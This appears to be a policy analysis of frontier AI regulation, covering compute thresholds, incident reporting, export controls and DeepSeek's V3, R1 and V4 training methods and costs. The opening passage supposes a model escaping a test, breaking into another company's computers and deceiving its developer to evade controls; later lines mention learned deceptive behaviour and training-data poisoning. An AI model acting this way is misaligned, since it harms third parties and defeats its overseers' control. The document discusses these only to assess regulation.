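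The rules on incidents are much weaker. Under all three laws, a developer has to report the theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model only if it leads to death or injury. If a model escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers, but nobody was hurt, the developer might not have to report it unless the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls and this had clearly increased the risk of a catastrophe. Regulators could therefore miss many of the accidents that would warn them of a larger one.

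EU regulators can learn of a model earlier, because providers have to notify the Commission of planned training runs above the threshold. But a company that made an existing model much more capable through internal inference alone wouldn't have to notify the Commission again.

### Small developers and modified models

Cheaper training weakens rules on AI developers mainly by increasing the number of companies that can build a dangerous model. Caputo points out that focusing on large pre-training runs let governments put the burden on big companies, which could best bear it, and spare ordinary users. If small companies can reach the same capabilities, a regulator has to choose between missing them and supervising many more firms.

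Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would then be inadequate. A second set of company rules might work if only a manageable number of smaller firms could build, for example, models that help with biological weapons. They doubt the number would stay manageable, and admit they have no very good answer if it doesn't. Strict limits on possessing or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They support heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. The findings in SB 53 also state that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that California may then need another law.

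Rules on users are not an obvious substitute for rules on developers. HB 1709, a Texas bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect decisions such as hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a business might have needed both just to draft a job advertisement with a language model. Users also have little ability to detect deceptive behaviour that a model learned in training.

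Open-weight models make coverage harder to maintain. If a large frontier developer publishes the weights of a model above 10²⁶ operations, it must also publish its risk assessments, because the California and New York laws count releasing a model for copying or modification as deployment. But somebody who downloads the model and removes its safeguards will rarely have any duties, because those laws define a frontier developer as one that has itself used enough computing power to pass the threshold, and fine-tuning usually needs far less. Lab rules can therefore affect a developer's decision to publish a model, but they have little effect after its release.

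The main reply is that spending and large-scale inference are still concentrated in a few companies. Anthropic, for example, spends more on compute than MiniMax or Zhipu AI. Greater use of inference strengthens this reply for dangers that grow with the number of copies of a model running, such as a company automating its own AI research. A small developer might train an equally capable model, but it couldn't run nearly as many copies.

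Many people also depend on the large companies' services, so an attacker who planted malicious text in a popular model's training data could cause failures across the economy, even if the model had no special ability to do harm. Rules on a handful of companies cover most of this danger.

Rules on AI developers do much less about an attack that needs only one success, since an attacker can run an open-weight model on a single server without relying on a large AI company. Here the rules mostly give governments early warning, in the half a year or so before an open-weight model has the same ability as the developer's model.

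### Foreign developers and enforcement

Export controls can restrict a foreign developer without its cooperation because they apply to the companies that supply its chips. A law on AI labs has to be enforceable against the developer itself. New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so it could cover a foreign company that sold its service to New Yorkers and passed the compute and revenue tests. That company would have a reason to comply, since it could lose those customers. A company that only published its weights online might have no office, bank account or sales in New York, in which case the state would struggle to collect a fine.

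A change in federal law could also end the state rules much faster than technical progress could. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Levi and colleagues see the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork of state rules. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, calls for an enforceable federal framework. ARI argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

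That criticism also applies to Illinois's audits. The auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law and followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other and the payment can't depend on the result. Still, the auditor can examine unredacted documents and internal controls, which would be much better than reading only what the company has published.

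The state penalties are small for companies of this size. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum is $300 million. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under the Illinois law, and that the Illinois and New York laws rule out private lawsuits. In California, employees can sue if a developer retaliates against them for reporting a danger. This right may matter more than the fines, because staff are often the only people outside management who know about a problem with an unreleased model.

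Regulators also need enough technical staff. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how New York gave its financial regulator broad powers to make and enforce rules. Large frontier developers will have to register with a new office there and share its running costs. This funding protects the office from some budget cuts, but it can still hire only a limited number of specialists. Ten specialists could supervise one company each, but if a hundred companies could build dangerous models, each specialist would have to supervise ten.

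The US government is considering another way to get expertise, an industry body that regulates its own members. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a body that would make rules with the force of law and enforce them itself. Companies could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture the body or that its rules would stifle development. All frontier developers would have to follow the rules, so someone would still have to define a frontier developer. If the definition again required a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a company could leave the body's jurisdiction by finding a way to train its models with less compute.

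## How DeepSeek trained capable models with less compute

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer based in Hangzhou, has described its training methods in enough detail for outsiders to estimate how much compute it used. In December 2024 it released V3, an open-weight model that scored about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in DeepSeek's own tests. R1, a reasoning model built from V3, followed in January 2025. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Meta used about 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, which have faster links between chips, to train Llama 3.1 405B, according to Josephson.

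### What V3's techniques save

Some of V3's techniques make training cheaper, while others mainly help whoever runs the finished model.

| Technique | Effect on training | Effect on inference |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Far fewer operations per token | Far fewer operations per token, but the whole model still has to fit in memory |
| Compressed attention memory | Little direct saving | Much smaller cache, but more arithmetic on long texts |
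| 8-bit arithmetic | Up to double the speed for most multiplications, and less memory | Smaller weights, if the operator also runs the model in 8 bits |
| Predicting several tokens | Better results from the same text | Can speed up answers |
| Overlapping communication with computation | Less time spent waiting for data | No direct saving |

In an ordinary "dense" network, every parameter helps process every token. V3 divides most of its 671 billion parameters into small sub-networks called experts. In most layers, each token passes through one expert that all tokens share and eight of 256 others, which the model selects by a score. Each token therefore uses only about 37 billion parameters. A dense model of the same size would have needed 18 times as many operations to learn from the same text, though it would probably have been more capable.

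Different chips hold different experts, so if too many tokens go to a few experts, the other chips have to wait. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead slightly lowered the selection scores of experts when they were overloaded and raised them when they were underused.

V3's compressed attention cut the key-value cache by more than 90% by storing one short list of numbers for each token, from which the model can rebuild the longer lists it needs. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* explains that this rebuilding takes extra arithmetic. V3 does as much arithmetic for attention as for everything else once a text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Llama 3 70B. Epoch AI therefore considers V3 limited by arithmetic speed even on long texts, where Somala expected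 memory to be the limit. If Epoch AI is right, the slow arithmetic of Nvidia's H20 handicaps V3 more than most models.

Developers have usually trained language models with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of V3's multiplications. Because 8-bit numbers cover a small range, one unusually large value can ruin the precision of all the others that share its scale. DeepSeek reduced this problem by giving each small group of values its own scale. It also found that the H800 chip keeps only about 14 bits when adding up 8-bit products, which led to errors of nearly 2% in a preliminary test. To correct for this, DeepSeek regularly moved the partial sums to more precise circuits on the chip. It tested the method by training two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, and their loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit versions. Using 8-bit numbers makes each operation faster,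 which lowers the cost of a training run but not the number of operations (FLOP) it uses.

DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict tokens beyond the next one, which gives the model more to learn from each passage. After training, an operator can remove the part that makes these extra predictions, or use it to draft several tokens that the main model then checks together.

The last problem was the slow links between H800s. V3's experts are spread over many servers, and DeepSeek found that its chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as computing. Links inside a server carried 160 GB a second, and links between servers carried only 50 GB. Epoch AI calculates that if all the traffic had used the slower links, sending tokens to their experts in the forward pass would alone have taken 11 days. The other exchanges could have brought the total to more than 55 days, the length of the whole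 run. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers and scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data for one group of tokens while computing on another.

### Checking the training compute

At the usual six operations per token for each parameter in use, V3's pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek reports that pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, or about 54 days. This implies that each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI assumes that DeepSeek used a version of the H800 with a peak of 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, in which case the chips ran at 23% of their peak speed. If they had the H100's full arithmetic speed, the share would be about 17%. Both shares are low but believable for a mixture-of-experts model trained on chips with slow links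 between them.

Epoch AI finds no evidence that DeepSeek underreported its costs. The calculation shows that the published figures are consistent with each other, but it would not show whether a company had understated both the amount of training text and the chip-hours. Outsiders can verify the size of an open-weight model but not how many tokens it was trained on.

Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, between 11 and 12 times as much as V3. Divided by Meta's chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip, almost exactly the same as for V3. DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic and careful scheduling therefore seem only to have made up for slower links and the overhead of using experts. V3 was cheaper to train because it needed far fewer operations. The two models learned from similar amounts of text, but Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model that uses 11 times as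 many parameters for each token.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek calculated the cost of V3 by assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also excludes salaries and the full price of the chips, although a rental rate covers part of the cost of owning them. In post-training, DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly by distilling an internal model from the R1 series. The $10,000 for post-training presumably excludes the cost of training that R1 model.

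A single training run can cost far less than a company spends in total. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei cites a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which he values at around $1 billion, though he stresses that the number may be wrong. If it is right, training V3 used about 0.6% of the hours those chips could supply in a year. A rival that copied V3's published methods could skip many of DeepSeek's experiments, so $5.6 million is a better guide to the cost of reproducing V3 than to the cost of developing it.

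### From V3 to R1

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek took the version of V3 that had not yet been post-trained and used reinforcement learning without showing it any worked solutions. The model wrote several answers to each question. Software gave one reward for a correct result, which it could check in mathematics or programming, and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format.

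The method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each answer with the others to the same question. If answer i receives reward rᵢ, its score is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and each correct answer earns a reward of 1, the correct answers score about +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the rest and the model learns nothing from that question. This is one reason why reinforcement learning works much better on a model that is already good, and why Epoch AI thinks most of the difficulty in making R1 was getting a strong, cheap base model like V3.

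During training, R1-Zero's answers became longer and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

For R1, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and fine-tuned it on thousands of readable examples before using reinforcement learning. It then collected about 600,000 examples of good reasoning from the resulting model, added 200,000 examples of other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model again on all of them. A final stage of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, only slightly higher than R1-Zero. It improved most over R1-Zero at following instructions and giving answers that people prefer, but did slightly worse on graduate-level science questions.

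In September 2025, DeepSeek published R1's training cost, $294,000. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that the training used 512 H800 chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes that this figure excludes the much larger cost of training V3. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, $294,000 buys 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what V3 needed.

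*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or 5.3 million answers in total. If the answers averaged 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and each token took about eight operations per active parameter, this part of the training took roughly 10²² FLOP, less than half a per cent of V3's pre-training. Epoch AI had estimated 6 × 10²³ FLOP before DeepSeek published how many answers each step used. It had assumed about 65,000 and named this as the biggest uncertainty in its calculation.

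Even if the later stages doubled the total, R1's training added less than 1% to V3's operations but about 5% to its chip-hours. Chips probably spent most of reinforcement learning generating text, which uses little of their arithmetic capacity. A FLOP count can therefore understate the hardware and money this kind of training requires.

DeepSeek also used R1's output to train several smaller models, which reasoned better than the ordinary post-trained versions of the same models. This kind of distillation can take very little compute. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 examples DeepSeek collected for R1 contained about 6.4 billion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model once on that much text would take about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or ten days on a single A100 at full speed.

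### Whether V3 beat the trend

Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 did no more than continue an existing decline in training costs. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about 4× a year through better hardware and algorithms combined. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third to a quarter as much to train. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by an amount equivalent to another factor of two in cost. By this reasoning, V3 would be on trend if it cost about an eighth as much to train as Sonnet.

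Amodei disclosed only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If it cost $45 million, V3's $5.6 million was an eighth of that, which is on trend. If it cost $30 million, V3 was only 5.4 times cheaper and fell short of the trend. Outsiders can't check Sonnet's cost, and the factor of two is Amodei's judgement. He was also arguing for tighter export controls and running a competitor, so he had reasons to play down what DeepSeek had achieved.

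The best evidence that V3 beat the trend comes from comparing it with Meta's models. V3 appeared five months after Llama 3.1 405B and did better in DeepSeek's tests, with less than a tenth of the training compute. Even if the compute needed for a given level of performance falls 10-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, it should have fallen only 2.6-fold in five months. Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute as V3 and performed much worse.

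But Meta's largest model is a poor baseline because, as Shah pointed out, its training was inefficient. Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories in software efficiency. V3 was probably well ahead of the trend among published models, but close to or slightly behind the trend among all frontier models. It would have looked like a sudden jump to a regulator who could see only published models.

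Observers also disagree about why DeepSeek became so efficient. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may have accelerated China's progress, as engineers learned to do more with limited compute. Amodei denies that the controls were the main cause. The H800's slow links clearly gave DeepSeek a reason to work hard on communication between chips. However, DeepSeek had already used compressed attention and its mixture-of-experts design in V2, V3's predecessor, and both would save a developer money regardless of how many chips it had. Scarcity probably explains some of the engineering but not most of the reduction in operations.

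### What changed in V4

DeepSeek kept V3's basic design for its next generation. It released two models, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, on 24 April 2026 (DeepSeek model documentation, 2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes them as preview versions. The compute figures below use the same formula as for V3. The last two rows compare the V4 models with V3.2, a later version of V3, on a text of a million tokens.

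| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training text | 14.8 trillion tokens | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Estimated pre-training compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Arithmetic per new token, relative to V3.2 | – | 10% | 27% |
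| Cache size, relative to V3.2 | – | 7% | 10% |

V4-Pro took about three times as much pre-training compute as V3, which puts it just below 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate leaves out post-training and the arithmetic for attention, so the total may well be above 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate is also harder to check than V3's, because DeepSeek gave V3's chip-hours in the abstract of its report, while the abstract for V4 gives only the models' sizes and the amount of training text.

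V4-Flash took less pre-training compute than V3, yet its base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's internal tests. When allowed to reason for longer, V4-Flash came close to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks, despite using about a quarter as much pre-training compute. It remained behind on the most difficult agent tasks and on factual knowledge. The gap in factual knowledge fits Villalobos and Atkinson's expectation that extra inference would help less there.

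The biggest technical change is in how the models read long texts. V4 alternates between two kinds of compressed attention, and a technical summary, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, gives the settings for V4-Pro. The first kind merges the stored entries for every four tokens into one, which leaves 250,000 entries for a million-token text, and the model reads only the 1,024 most relevant for each new token. The second merges the entries for every 128 tokens into one, which leaves about 7,800, and the model reads them all. With both, the model also reads the last 128 tokens in more detail. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that the cache of stored entries is about 2% of the size needed by a common older design.

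These savings matter most for agents and for models that reason at length. On a short text, attention accounts for little of the computation, and V4-Pro probably needs more arithmetic than V3 because it uses a third more parameters for each token.

DeepSeek also adopted Muon, a different procedure for updating the parameters, which it credits with faster and more stable learning. It widened the connections that carry information between layers, and limited how much they can amplify a signal because earlier versions of these wider connections often made training unstable. In post-training, DeepSeek now uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming. It then distils them into one model, which generates its own answers and learns to match the specialists' predictions for those answers.

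V4 also stores most of its parameters in 4 bits each. Current chips don't multiply 4-bit numbers faster than 8-bit ones, so for now the main benefit is lower memory use. V4-Pro still needs about 800 GB for its parameters, slightly more than a server with eight H20s can hold. V4-Flash needs roughly 150 GB and fits on two H20s.

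## What DeepSeek's record shows about each kind of control

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip that American rules allowed Nvidia to sell to China until October 2023. What V3 implies about export controls therefore depends on what the rules covered when DeepSeek got its chips, as well as on how efficiently it used them.

### The chips DeepSeek had

Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, both then at the research institute RAND, wrote in The Wire China in early 2025 that DeepSeek had acquired 10,000 A100s before the first controls. Heim had earlier told ChinaTalk that the number was reportedly 20,000. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes that estimates of how many H100s and H800s DeepSeek had also varied widely.

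| Chips | Position under US rules | Evidence that DeepSeek had them |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, 10,000 to 20,000 | Exportable until October 2022 | Outside researchers |
| Nvidia H800, at least 2,048 | Exportable until October 2023 | DeepSeek's own report on V3 |
| All Nvidia Hopper chips, perhaps 50,000 | Depends on the model and date | A report that Amodei cited but said might be wrong |
| Nvidia Blackwell, number unknown | Barred from export to China | An unnamed US official and a former OpenAI researcher |
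| Huawei Ascend, number unknown | US rules restrict Huawei's access to chipmaking tools | Huawei, and unnamed sources |

The A100s alone could have trained V3. Running at a fifth of their peak speed, roughly the share DeepSeek got from its H800s, 10,000 of them would have finished V3's pre-training in about two months. Export controls don't remove chips a company already owns, so the October 2022 rules came too late to prevent a model of this size.

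A stock of old chips becomes less useful as training runs grow. The same A100s would need six months to pre-train V4-Pro, and more than three years for a run as large as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Meanwhile, DeepSeek would have to stop using them for experiments and for serving customers.

According to Lin and Heim, the Commerce Department realised within a month that the H800 made its 2022 rules ineffective, but took until October 2023 to ban the chip. They argue that a faster ban would have forced DeepSeek to use H20s, which do arithmetic 6.7 times more slowly than H100s. If 2,048 H20s had run at the same share of their peak speed as the H800s did, they would have taken about a year to train V3 instead of 54 days. The real slowdown would probably have been smaller, because a slower chip spends less of its time waiting for data. DeepSeek could also have used its A100s.

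Much less is known about the hardware used to train V4. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* reports that the official thought the chips were in Inner Mongolia and expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of them, but wouldn't say how DeepSeek had obtained them. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. According to Singh, Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, also said in November that his research had found that DeepSeek used Blackwells for its latest model. Outsiders couldn't settle the question by examining V4, because a model's weights don't reveal which chips it was trained on.

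Huawei says its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* adds that DeepSeek didn't specify whether it had also used Nvidia's. The evidence that Huawei's chips can run the trained model is clearer. Chow and Chen report that Huawei had adapted its newest Ascend chips to run V4 on the day of its release. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the company says it tested, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, software that overlaps communication with computation. For ordinary inference, this software was 1.5 to 1.73 times faster than software without the overlap.

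This software also makes limits on the speed of links between chips less effective. DeepSeek calculates that V4-Pro needs one gigabyte (GB) a second of link bandwidth for every 6.1 trillion operations a second. At 340 trillion operations a second, the average for the H800s that trained V3, a chip would need about 55 GB a second. That is close to the 50 GB a second that DeepSeek had between its servers when it trained V3.

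DeepSeek now plans to depend more on Huawei. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. In November, Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips.

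### Whether efficiency defeated the chip controls

When DeepSeek released R1, some commentators argued that efficient software had made chip controls pointless. According to Rhodium Group, they reasoned that the controls were based on the assumption that a company needs a huge number of the newest chips to compete at the frontier, and DeepSeek had apparently competed without them. DeepSeek also sold access to R1 for about 4% of what OpenAI charged for o1.

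Rhodium Group replies that developers outside China will adopt the same techniques and use them to build bigger models, so compute will still matter. Lin and Heim add that the price comparison may partly reflect thin profit margins at DeepSeek. They thought the controls had not yet had time to work, because DeepSeek had used chips from before the rules and chips that the first version of the rules did not cover. They expected a chip shortage to limit experiments and service to users more than any single training run.

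They also reject the idea that scarcity made DeepSeek innovative. They argue that if it did, poorly equipped start-ups should lead the field, instead of companies that have invested over $500 million in chips. Liang named "the embargo on high-end chips" as DeepSeek's main constraint.

Events in 2026 mostly support Lin and Heim. DeepSeek launched V4-Pro at $3.48 per million output tokens and V4-Flash at $0.28, according to Tom's Hardware. V4-Pro therefore costs about twelve times as much, although it uses less than four times as many parameters per token. Geo News (2026) reports that DeepSeek blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity" and expected V4-Pro's price to fall sharply once Huawei's new systems arrived in large numbers.

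The shortage had not ended by November. DeepSeek began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read, and people familiar with the matter told reporters that it was moving chips to training. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly for lack of compute. Lin and Heim predicted this pattern, in which a shortage limits service and experiments while new models still appear.

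American rules did not cause all of this shortage. Beijing left hundreds of thousands of approved H200s waiting in Hong Kong, and demand for AI services has grown. Lin and Heim's explanation is hard to disprove, because defenders of the controls can attribute every Chinese success to a loophole and every shortage to the rules.

V5 will be a better test of chip controls than V3 was. If DeepSeek trains V5 mainly on Huawei chips and it keeps pace with American models, controls on Nvidia's chips will have lost some of their effect because China found a substitute, regardless of changes in algorithmic efficiency. Controls on chipmaking equipment could still limit the number of chips. Hindustan Times reports that Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. One of China's largest data centres, which holds many of those chips, has about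 7% of the computing power of the largest in the United States.

### How far DeepSeek trails the frontier

Estimates of DeepSeek's lag depend on who measures it and which tasks they use.

| Model | Basis of the comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| V3, December 2024 | Release of GPT-4o, which V3 roughly matched in DeepSeek's tests | About 7 months |
| R1, January 2025 | First release of OpenAI's o1 | About 4 months |
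| V4-Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's own estimate from reasoning benchmarks | 3 to 6 months |
| V4-Pro, April 2026 | US government tests on a suite of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| V4-Pro, April 2026 | UK government tests of hacking skills only | 4 to 7 months |

The eight-month figure comes from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, published by its parent agency NIST, also found that the company's models performed worse than the best American ones. DeepSeek's own estimate is shorter partly because it covers only reasoning, where V4-Pro does relatively well. DeepSeek acknowledges a clearer gap with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on factual knowledge.

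The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that V4-Pro had the same lag as GLM-5.2. That was shorter than the lag of six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. The gap narrowed while export controls were in force, which is some evidence against the idea that the controls were making China fall further behind. But the estimate covers only the cyber abilities of two models.

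A later test was less favourable to Chinese open-weight models. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine to measure how far a model gets towards a working attack. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Models that lag by a few months on average can therefore be much further behind on the hardest tasks. DeepSeek made neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2, so the result doesn't provide a new figure for its models.

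These lags put a rough upper limit on how long chip controls delayed DeepSeek. If DeepSeek would at best have matched the frontier without the controls, they delayed it by no more than its total lag, which was about seven months for V3 and eight for V4-Pro on CAISI's measure. The delay was shorter if talent, money or American companies' earlier start explains part of the gap.

The delay from chip controls was probably close to zero for V3, since DeepSeek already owned enough A100s. For V4-Pro it could be several months, given the shortages that DeepSeek and its engineers describe. The controls may therefore have become more effective between the two models, even though training became cheaper. The US government also changed the rules several times in those sixteen months, so we can't tell from the record how quickly a fixed set of chip controls loses its effect.

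### Where DeepSeek's models fall under the thresholds

The thresholds stayed the same over this period, which makes DeepSeek's record more informative about them.

| Model | Estimated pre-training compute | EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP | US state threshold of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 times too small | 30 times too small |
| V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 times too small | 40 times too small |
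| V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Too close to call | About 10 times too small |

Under the EU's current rules, V3 would count as a general-purpose model because it generates language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, but it would not be presumed to pose systemic risk. The same would be true of R1, since reinforcement learning added less than 1% to V3's training compute.

The European Commission could still have designated either model. The case for designating R1 would have been fairly strong, because the Act's test is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and R1 matched the results OpenAI had reported for o1. But the Commission would probably have acted only after seeing R1's results, when anyone could already download its weights. California's SB 53 has no comparable power, so its duties for frontier developers could not have applied to either model.

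The estimate of V4-Pro's pre-training compute is only 3% below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within the calculation's uncertainty. DeepSeek rounds the figures it gives for the model's size and the amount of training text, and rounding alone allows a range of about 9.5 to 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimate also omits the arithmetic for attention. Based on V4-Pro's published design, including it would add very roughly 3 to 6% for training texts of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, enough to bring the total to about the threshold.

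Whether V4-Pro crosses the threshold could also depend on how the Commission treats post-training. Its guidelines exclude the compute used to train a teacher model, so DeepSeek might be able to leave out the training of the specialist models it distilled into V4-Pro. The compute V4-Pro used to generate answers while learning from them would presumably count. The guidelines also accept errors of up to 30%, so DeepSeek could honestly estimate a total on either side of the threshold.

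V4-Flash is the clearest example of a capable model that a compute threshold misses. DeepSeek says it about matches GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tasks when it reasons at length. Its pre-training took about a twenty-sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. Even if the compute needed for a given capability fell 60-fold a year, it would have fallen only about 18-fold in that time.

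That comparison exaggerates the fall in training compute. V4-Flash uses extra inference to reach those scores, DeepSeek ran the tests itself, and the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Still, a regulator who relied on compute alone would have ignored V4-Flash. At most one of the four DeepSeek models discussed here (V3, R1, V4-Flash and V4-Pro) would have exceeded the EU threshold.

### Which duties can reach DeepSeek

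The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers have fairly light duties for models below the systemic-risk threshold, and even lighter ones if they release the model under a free and open licence. In that case, they mainly have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

If V4-Pro counted as a systemic-risk model, DeepSeek would also have the Act's stricter duties, such as testing. These duties could still influence what DeepSeek does before it publishes a model. The duty to keep the model secure would achieve much less, because anyone can download the weights once DeepSeek has published them.

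As far as outsiders can tell, the three American state laws have never imposed frontier duties on DeepSeek, because none of its known models comes near 10²⁶ operations. American lab rules have therefore lost no coverage of its work. A trigger based on a company's annual spending, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, might cover DeepSeek. Amodei's figure of around $1 billion for its reported Hopper chips doesn't show whether it would, because that is the value of a stock built up over years.

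Regulators have had more success against DeepSeek's app than against its models. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority, acting under privacy law, ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The order did not affect people who ran downloaded copies of the model on their own computers.

Governments can also test open-weight models without the developer's help, as CAISI and AISI did with V4-Pro. The US AI Action Plan instructs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. These tests show customers and security officials what a published model can do, but they happen after release and don't cover models that DeepSeek uses only internally.

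Washington could go further and restrict the use of Chinese open-weight models. Singh reports that policymakers have discussed restrictions and that Chinese developers are worried about a ban. A ban would bind American businesses and the websites that host the weights, so DeepSeek could lose users and influence, but someone planning an attack could still keep a copy of the weights.

Better safeguards would face the same difficulty. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without any refusals. A law binding Moonshot could require it to train the model to refuse, but users with the weights could often undo that training.

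### The distillation allegations

American companies and officials say that DeepSeek's models learned from stronger American ones. The official who spoke to Reuters in February 2026 said that DeepSeek's next model had probably relied on distilling models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar allegations, according to Deccan Herald. Around the time of V4's release, the State Department told its embassies to warn foreign governments that DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies had allegedly stolen intellectual property, according to Tom's Hardware.

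The official's statement is weak evidence. The official is anonymous and works for a government that is trying to restrain DeepSeek, and the companies making similar claims compete with DeepSeek. The official was also describing a model expected within a week, but V4 came out two months later, so the remarks may not apply to the final version.

DeepSeek has answered part of the charge. When it published R1's training cost in September 2025, it acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said this was incidental and not deliberate. That explanation covers V3 and R1 but not V4.

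In its account of V4's post-training, DeepSeek describes distillation only from its own specialist models. For tasks whose answers software can't check, it says the model learned to grade its own attempts against written criteria. Deccan Herald, by contrast, describes the alleged practice as having an established model judge a newer model's answers. Outsiders can't tell from the published weights whether an American model was also used.

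The allegation is technically plausible because distillation needs little data. The examples DeepSeek collected for R1 were equivalent to about 0.02% of the text used to pre-train V4-Pro. A company could obtain enough answers from a rival's model to be useful at a tiny fraction of the cost of pre-training.

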